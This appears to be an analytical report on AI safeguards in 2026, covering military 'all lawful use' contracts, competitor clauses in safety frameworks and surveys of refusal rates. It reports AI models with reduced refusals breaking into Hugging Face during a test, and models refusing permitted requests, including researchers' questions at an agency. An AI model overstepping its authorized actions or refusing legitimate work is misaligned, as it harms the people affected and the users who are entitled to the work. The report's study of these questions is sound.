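Firms can still weaken the arrangement by competing over how easily they approve people. OpenAI has said it wants its cyber tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse", and Anthropic, after starting with a small selected group, announced plans to offer Mythos-class capabilities to many more organizations through its verification program. The reason may simply be that both firms trust their checks more as they gain experience. But a firm that approved customers carelessly to win business would become less robust even though its public threshold stayed strict, and outsiders would find that hard to see.

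The most useful evidence would be how many impostors each firm caught and how many it missed. OpenAI's August and September announcements give the number of approved organizations but no figures for rejections, suspensions or misuse. The controls they describe include identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations and, from September 1, hardware security keys for individual accounts. A hardware key makes it harder to steal an approved account, but it doesn't stop an approved employee from deliberately misusing their access.

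These controls also don't cover what happened in July, when no user intended harm. Models working for OpenAI, with their refusals reduced, broke into Hugging Face during a test the company had authorized. An identity check would have approved the request. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from their own behavior as well as from misuse. It now strongly encourages Daybreak customers who use its coding tool to turn on a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run.

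## Military contracts and the demand for "all lawful uses"

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided how far to loosen their cyber safeguards for customers they had checked, but the US military wanted to make that decision itself. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the defense department), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) took this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general. Hegseth also told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

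Permissive contract terms differ from a chatbot's willingness to answer, because a contract limit doesn't stop the model from responding. It only gives the provider grounds to object afterwards, if it learns of the use. The department was using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the model's usage policy already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the exclusions, so deleting them would not by itself have changed any answer Claude Gov gave.

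### The two uses Anthropic excluded

In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That fall it told the company to remove every usage restriction before Claude could join GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving its staff access to commercial models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, even in February 2026, when it relaxed its company-wide safety policy.

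In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each limit (Amodei, 2026). On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and said the department had turned down his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

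The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) pointed out that the two sides might still have disagreed about what counts as "surveillance" or "autonomous". Anthropic told Fortune that the department's last offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

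### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on February 27, the day the government cut Anthropic off. The main clause, which the company published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), is: "The Department of War may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called a demand for "all lawful use" highly unusual. OpenAI says that these limits remain:

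- no mass domestic surveillance;
- no directing of autonomous weapons;
- no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring;
- access through the cloud only, so the department cannot install the models on weapons or other devices;
- filters that OpenAI runs and updates itself, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved;
- no use by the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, without a new agreement.

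OpenAI's contract is weaker on weapons than Anthropic's exclusion. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department writes its own policy, so it could change what the clause forbids. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. But the published wording gives a version date only for the directive on testing autonomous weapons.

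OpenAI relies more on the cloud restriction, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. This is convincing for a drone that has lost contact with its operators, but less so for one that takes instructions over a network.

On surveillance, the two firms ended up much closer. OpenAI's first wording barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. After widespread criticism (The Intercept, 2026), OpenAI announced new language on March 2 that bars deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, the example Amodei had given. Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and a ban on deliberate surveillance still does not clearly cover that.

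OpenAI can enforce its limits more effectively because it can run its own filters on the department's requests, whereas Anthropic could only rely on the department to keep its word. If OpenAI's account of the arrangement is accurate, it therefore kept more control in practice despite conceding more in the written terms. OpenAI says it does not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. One likely reason is that OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general rule and tied its limits mostly to existing law, while Anthropic wanted to exclude some legal uses.

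The terms for xAI and Google are less clear. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) describes plans to put Grok on classified and unclassified military networks. Hegseth's order covered every AI contract, so any deal with either firm should include the "any lawful use" clause, but it is uncertain whether they negotiated extra limits as OpenAI did. The department praised developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for its missions, in a statement that garymarklevin reposted in *AI and the DoD*. Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with that approach and filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

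### Who should decide

The government's case is based on democratic authority, since voters choose the commander-in-chief and the representatives who write the laws, but not the people who write a company's usage policy. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that control over the military rests with the president and the department, "not a tech company". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes his post.

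Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier keeping control over the lawful uses of a tool that critical missions depend on, because commanders then can't be sure the tool will be available.

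Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, that it could choose another supplier, and that Anthropic would help it switch. On this view, a contract limit describes what the company is selling, and a buyer who dislikes it can go elsewhere.

A usage limit gives an AI company less power when the buyer can easily replace the company. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. That suggests Anthropic had little power to constrain the military, though Hegseth could also use the rivals' willingness to press Anthropic to loosen its terms. But switching took time. Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, and the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

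The argument from democratic authority is stronger on surveillance than on weapons. Whether the government may buy Americans' location data is a political question, and Congress can change the law. But a developer may know more than legislators do about whether its model can reliably select the right target, which is partly a technical question. And the department itself, rather than Congress, issued the directive that governs autonomous weapons, which an appointed secretary can revise.

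Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, describes Anthropic's limits as much broader. He said on CNBC in November that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that the department's suppliers could not depend on Claude because many of them develop weapons. The court record describes only two remaining limits on the department's own use. Michael may have meant the stricter commercial terms that apply to contractors.

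### From ultimatum to court

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

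At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military, and in early March he formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. Anthropic sued on March 9 in both California and Washington, DC, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

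On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked both the designation before her and Trump's order, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. She wrote that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. It said that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" did not justify interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

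The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | Designation under defense procurement law | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Judge Lin's, in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

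Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a fair process. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department also kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, writing "we are very close here". Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had no hostile motive but held that the broader law did not require one. The dissenting judge thought that this law required malicious intent too. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the court found that the order was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than to its public advocacy.

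The majority's evidence mixed contract terms with refusals by the model. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists an example of each. Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would breach its terms of use. The refusals were a fault in the model's behavior, apparently at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic helped fix the problem. The department also feared that lives might be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. A trained refusal could cause that, but a contract clause could not, because Anthropic had no way to enforce it. Accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed the risk, because the model would have had the same training.

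Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also gave weight to Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to push updates. Every AI developer trains its own models, and OpenAI also runs and updates filters on the department's system, so on this reasoning OpenAI has at least as much power to interfere as Anthropic. Its main protection is that the department agreed to the arrangement. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the ruling against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

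On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can order contractors to remove Claude from its projects. Michael said in November that the department was not using Claude for war or supply-chain work.

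### Customers won and lost

The limits helped Anthropic with consumers. In the days after OpenAI announced its deal, ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300%, and Claude briefly replaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. The rise in uninstalls may have been small in number, since few people uninstall an app on a normal day, and a brief lead in downloads doesn't show how many new users stayed or paid. But OpenAI took the reaction seriously. The Decoder reports that it published details of the contract and answered questions on X under pressure from users. The stricter surveillance wording followed within days.

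This episode is consistent with the evidence that users dislike refusals. A limit on military use doesn't change how Claude answers ordinary users' questions, so those users could reward Anthropic for its principles without putting up with a stricter chatbot, as they had to with the filters on Fable 5.

The limits cost Anthropic more than the $200 million agreement. The designation pushed contractors to drop Claude, and Anthropic told the court in March that cancellations could reach hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It has since claimed billions in lost business, though no court has confirmed this, according to the Romanian report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in Adevărul. OpenAI, which had stayed out of classified work because it thought its safeguards weren't ready, gained a place on the military's classified systems.

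Despite the dispute, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, the most any company has raised in a stock market debut. The shares closed 17% above the offer price, then lost much of that gain before trading opened the next morning, when Michael repeated on television that the company was a supply chain risk. The shares had already fallen from a high of $115.10 to $97.17 on the first day, so his remarks cannot explain the whole decline.

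## Safety frameworks that let a firm relax when a rival does

When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, Hegseth could point to rivals that had raised no such concerns. Some AI companies make a similar comparison in their *safety frameworks*, the published documents that set out which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what safeguards they require before releasing a model that has them. In several of these frameworks, a company's own requirements depend partly on what its rivals do.

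### What a model adds to the danger

*Marginal risk* is the extra danger a model adds to what is already available. A chatbot that repeats a chemistry fact found in every library adds almost none. This is generally a sensible way to judge models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI. The difficulty is choosing what to compare the model with.

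Suppose, using invented numbers, that two attacks of some kind succeed each year without AI models. If either of two firms sells a capable model with weak safeguards, ten succeed, and if both do, eleven succeed. The two firms together add nine attacks, but each adds only one compared with a world where the other's model is already on sale. On that basis, both can truthfully claim that their own model hardly matters, and neither takes responsibility for the remaining seven attacks.

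A fixed baseline avoids this problem because a rival's new release doesn't change it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help with known weapons than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tracks only dangers that are "net new", meaning nobody could cause them without frontier AI, and it credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023.

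These baselines determine when a model counts as dangerous. Both companies consider their competitors later, when they decide how well to protect a dangerous model or whether to hold it back.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

The clause dates from April 2025. It covers only models that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It therefore has no bearing on erotica or political questions. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. It must meet three conditions:

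1. It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to a shorter line in OpenAI's announcement, "we may adjust our requirements". The conditions partly answer that criticism, because a firm that follows them can never be the laxest. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes undefined terms of this kind and warns that providers who measure risk relative to competitors could collectively weaken their standards.

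Another passage in OpenAI's framework lets rivals' conduct affect its decisions under fewer conditions. The company's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, subject to approval by OpenAI's leaders. Among other things, the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence about rivals' safeguards. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards as sufficient without announcing that it had lowered a requirement. The company promises to publish its reasons for major releases, so outsiders might still notice.

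OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework on September 1, 2026, when it classified its new flagship model, Astra, as its first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*). But OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the clause may change.

### What replaced Anthropic's pledge to pause

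Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic described the policy as applying whether or not other developers did the same.

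Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ended that arrangement when it took effect on February 24. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other firms do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay its models only in certain circumstances. The table summarizes the commitments in version 3.4, the July revision.

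| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
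| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate AI research, for example by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also leave out the case that worries critics most, in which several firms are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover, but does not commit to doing so.

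Anthropic removed the rule that required it to stop developing a potentially dangerous model, but it did not adopt a rule requiring it to continue. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* therefore overstates the change when it reports that Anthropic will no longer stop if a competitor has already released a similar model.

OpenAI may lower its requirement when a rival is lax, while Anthropic promises to strengthen its own plan when rivals are careful. Anthropic's last commitment in the table is the only one under which a single competitor's better safeguard should lead the company to improve its own.

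Anthropic described its reason as a collective action problem. The total danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful firm could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. City AM quotes Anthropic's complaint that government policy had shifted toward competitiveness and that safety had gained little traction in Washington. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". It adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

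This is a reasonable argument about pausing, but a much weaker one for loosening filters. A firm that stops training may fall behind the leading models, while a firm with a strict biology filter mostly loses some biologists as customers. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference. The company promises to keep its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones, whatever its rivals do. But the policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the promise did not cover the rule on finding software flaws that Anthropic loosened in September.

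Anthropic also has a procedure for using marginal risk to justify a decision. If it finds that the industry's models pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to stay more protective than the rival it compares itself with.

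### Whether a firm has used these provisions

Neither company appears to have used its provision by late 2026. Anthropic wrote in both the February and July versions of its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its clause, and its public decisions have mostly tightened its safeguards. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, although this adds about 20% to the computing they need.

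OpenAI also suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company said this put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. Anthropic separately delayed the start of training on new frontier models by six weeks. Both firms therefore held back their own work without checking that rivals would do the same, though OpenAI had a strong reason to act anyway because its agents had been involved in a series of security incidents.

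Rivals can affect a firm's safeguards even when the firm makes no formal decision under these clauses. Anthropic's July rule on searches for software flaws applies marginal risk to individual requests, so it shifts as other models improve. Anthropic need not announce an exception to its safety policy when the rule shifts.

### Three firms that copy the laxest

Suppose three firms sell equally capable models. An expert needs 40 hours to get past firm A's safeguards, 20 hours for firm B's and 10 for firm C's. The same rule lets each firm weaken its safeguards as long as this makes the easiest route to dangerous help no more than a tenth easier.

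| Step | Firm A (hours) | Firm B (hours) | Firm C (hours) | Easiest route (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A copies C | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B copies C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C goes a tenth lower | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| A goes a tenth below C | 8.1 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| B goes a tenth below A | 8.1 | 7.3 | 9 | 7.3 |

Each cut follows the rule, yet after seven successive cuts of a tenth, the easiest route takes 4.8 hours, less than half the original time. Each firm compared its safeguards with the laxest ones at that moment rather than with the original ones. GovAI calls this the "boiling frog" effect. It also describes a faster version, in which many firms lower their safeguards at once after a single firm defects, as A and B do here when they copy C.

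OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would change the result. If all three firms followed it, A and B would stop just above 10 hours, and C could not go lower because it would have no laxer rival to cite. But if C did not adopt the condition and kept cutting, A and B could keep cutting too, as long as they stayed slightly more protective than C.

Copying a rival's weaker safeguards does harm even before the weakest safeguards on the market get weaker. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, of whom 500 use A, 300 use B and 200 use C. Each tries only the chatbot they already use and gives up after 15 hours. At first, only C's safeguards can be broken in that time, so 200 people succeed. Once A and B have copied C, all 1,000 do. The claim that A and B added no risk is true only if the other 800 were all willing to switch to C.

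GovAI points to accidents that involve no attacker, such as models giving bad health advice or assisting suicide attempts, and expects them to increase with the number of users. A firm's own customers are no safer from these accidents when a rival is laxer, so if the firm weakens its protections too, more people are likely to come to harm.

The example also assumes that each firm knows how strong its rivals' safeguards are. GovAI says it is very difficult in practice to evaluate a competitor's model accurately or to be sure that its safeguards are weaker. For example, a firm can't see which accounts a rival monitors or bans. If firm A underestimated C's safeguards and cut its own to match, A could become the easiest route.

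### When a lone restriction protects nobody

Supporters of marginal risk make the serious counterargument that if a rival sells the same dangerous help, a strict firm's refusal inconveniences its honest customers and only sends attackers elsewhere. Sacks used this reasoning after the Hugging Face lockout, when he saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handled.

The reply holds when attackers can get equally good help with the same task elsewhere, know where to find it and can afford it. The bypass that led the government to suspend Fable 5 may be such a case, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. In that case, blocking it in Fable 5 alone would have kept little from attackers.

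A firm may argue that relaxing a safeguard adds little risk because a rival's model already gives the same help. That argument is weaker when the two models are only similar overall, because the rival's may be much worse at the dangerous task. It also depends on the rival staying lax. A company that runs its own model can tighten it quickly, as xAI did when it restricted Grok's image editing about two weeks after introducing it. A firm that had relaxed its rules to match would then have been more permissive than xAI. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the argument is strongest when a capable open model already gives the same help and people can run it without expensive hardware.

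Even then, the argument justifies relaxing safeguards only for the specific help that is available elsewhere. OpenAI's clause covers a whole "capability area", so OpenAI could treat a rival's lax safeguards on finding software flaws as a reason to weaken its own against building exploits. The clause also requires that overall risk not rise meaningfully, which should prevent this if OpenAI assesses the two tasks separately.

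Shared rules would remove much of the reason for these clauses. In late 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common safety standards so that companies taking more precautions would not lose ground to less cautious rivals. InfoCom reports that they did not specify how anyone would enforce the standards or what role governments might play.

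## Whether refusal rates have fallen across the market

OpenAI has promised to announce any safeguard it relaxes because of a rival. A firm can also loosen its restrictions through ordinary model updates, without a formal decision, and outsiders would notice only that its models refused fewer requests. Several groups have counted refusals since 2024. Most asked models for lawful but controversial writing about politics and society, so their counts are more relevant to those subjects than to weapons or hacking.

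### Surveys repeated over time

In February 2024, researchers at the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that promotes freedom of expression, tested six leading AI systems. Its founder, Jacob Mchangama, told Big Think that the team sent 268 prompts, such as requests for a Facebook post for or against trans athletes in women's sports. Most of the chatbots often refused, although the posts would have been legal. The researchers also argued in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AI chatbots refuse to produce 'controversial' output* (2024) that the firms' usage policies fell short of United Nations standards.

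In a similar test in 2025, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) sent 64 prompts on themes such as elections, human rights and misinformation to each of eight models. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* reports that outright refusals had declined and become rare. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI engaged with a wider range of views than they had a year earlier. Grok 4 earned a perfect score, while the two Chinese models, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, ranked as the most restrictive.

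This comparison is the best evidence that refusal rates fell at several firms, but it is imprecise. The number of prompts and the list of models changed between the two rounds, and with 64 prompts a single refusal moves a model's rate by 1.6 percentage points. The researchers also found modest evidence that models sometimes argued against the view a prompt asked them to defend, which refusal rates don't capture. Every model except DeepSeek's wrote abstract arguments more readily than social media posts.

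Developers also report that their own models refuse less. Meta said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 more often gave general information in reply to an ambiguous request that its predecessor would have refused, and Google worked on reducing refusals of harmless requests in Gemini 2.5. These claims show that firms were trying to reduce refusals, but they can't be used to compare the firms because each chose its own test questions.

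SpeechMap, a volunteer project, shows a less consistent trend. It asks models to compose contentious speech and uses another model to classify each answer as complete, evasive or a denial. In April 2025, dev.ua's *Developer creates test to "assess freedom of speech" in AI chatbots* reported that OpenAI's models had become more reluctant over time to answer political prompts. The GPT-4.1 models, then new, were somewhat more willing to answer, but still less so than earlier OpenAI releases, according to All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test*. OpenAI's refusals therefore seem to have risen before they fell, a pattern that two surveys more than a year apart could easily miss.

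SpeechMap later began ranking firms by the scores of their recent models. On its first list, xAI came first and Mistral second, while OpenAI was 16th and Anthropic 18th of 19. In 2026 Anthropic scored 39.3%, while the best models from xAI and Mistral had reached about 98%. This is consistent with the think tank's finding, since a firm can refuse less than it used to and still refuse far more than its rivals. SpeechMap also marks down evasive answers, and some of its requests are for broadly offensive material.

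SpeechMap's 2026 update shows how much a model's score can depend on the judge, the model that sorts the answers. The project replaced its judge, mainly to save money, and rescored 569,000 existing answers from 269 models. The overall share of complete answers barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.6%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 34.9% to 29.0%, and one small Microsoft model rose by more than 10 points. The new judge is an xAI model, and Anthropic's average fell more than any other firm's. The xAI model was among the more accurate candidates when SpeechMap checked them against a sample it had partly reviewed by hand. Still, a shift of a few points between studies with different judges may not reflect any difference in how models answer.

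xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% when it reasoned before answering and 62.6% when it didn't. SpeechMap suggests that training a model to reason can change its other behavior if the developer doesn't monitor it. The 36-point gap is unlikely to be a policy, since xAI advertises permissiveness. Some of the change in any firm's refusal rate is probably accidental too.

### The same pages every two weeks

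Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, avoided many of these problems by repeatedly giving models the same text. Their system, AI Watchman, covers 421 social issues, from gun policy to freedom of speech in China. The team matched the issues to 3,121 Wikipedia pages, fixed the version of each page, and asked every model to repeat the text about once every two weeks. Wikipedia pages are neutral in tone, so a refusal should depend on the subject rather than inflammatory wording. The team also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text.

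| System | Average share refused or flagged, July to September 2025 | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | Least stable; rose on Israel and abortion |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | Lower than GPT-4.1 on almost all subjects; rose on abortion |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | No change between OpenAI's updates |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | Almost none; 7 pages switched between answer and refusal |
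| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | Almost none; 3 pages switched |

The refusal rate fell by about 70% from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, which agrees with OpenAI's own description of GPT-5. But GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as its reason in 69.8% of its refusals, against 5.2% for GPT-5. Without those cases, GPT-4.1 refused about 1.2% of pages and GPT-5 about 1.1%. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason, because GPT-4.1 called a page on the persecution of Uyghurs too long yet repeated longer pages in more than 380 cases. The true fall in refusals caused by the subject therefore lies somewhere between almost nothing and 70%.

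AI Watchman also detected increases in refusals that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In the week of September 2, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20% of them, and GPT-4.1 reached 30% soon afterwards. These percentages are based on very few pages. GPT-5's rise came from only two, so the abortion category must contain about ten.

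Because a model's answers vary by chance, the team ran some prompts 100 times on GPT-4.1. It openly refused to repeat the page titled "Abortion" 88 times and avoided the task the other 12 times. It refused 75 times to repeat "Anti-abortion movements", a page it had previously repeated. It never refused to repeat a page about skilled workers, which the team included for comparison. The rise in refusals on abortion was therefore probably real, though repeating the test can't show whether OpenAI intended it.

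AI Watchman's refusal rates leave out answers that avoid a task without openly declining it. For example, DeepSeek sometimes replaced a passage about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position, GPT-5 sometimes redacted passages, and some models agreed to repeat a text and then stopped partway through. OpenAI has trained GPT-5 to give safe partial answers instead of flat refusals, so a fall in its refusal count partly reflects a change in how it declines.

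### Snapshots from 2026

Warnings can also replace refusals. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models about 200 books that people had tried to remove from American schools and libraries, and 200 with no recorded challenges. They used 17 prompts per book, and 30 of the 40,800 answers were refusals. DeepSeek's model gave ten of them. Grok and GPT-4o each refused once, and Grok's refusal was about an unchallenged book.

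Grok therefore provided nothing about these books that its competitors withheld. It also gave warnings, such as a note about mature content, most often, in 51.9% of its answers about challenged books. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 37.7%. Firms might prefer warnings to refusals because, in Pasch's Arena data, models lost far fewer votes for warning users than for refusing.

Yu and colleagues collected their answers in February 2026 and have no earlier round for comparison, so their data can't show the shift from refusal to warning that they describe. GPT-4o, released in 2024, refused once in 6,800 answers, which suggests that models already discussed books with sexual themes freely then. The test covered summaries, recommendations and lesson plans for these books, not requests to write sexual scenes.

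In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about the leaders and institutions of each of ten places. Its study, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), compares five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia, turned off the cloud platforms' extra filters, and told each model to follow instructions exactly.

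On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The Board's text gives separate figures for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
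| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

An average can hide gaps like these. Llama 4 may well refuse fewer than 2% of Meta's test questions while refusing 30% of requests to criticize the rulers of these five countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 discussed almost every challenged book in the study by Yu and colleagues, but refused most of the flyers and limericks about restrictive governments. Models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits the think tank's finding that they tend to refuse requests for social media posts. Refusals seem to have fallen more for requests to discuss a controversy than for requests to help someone campaign.

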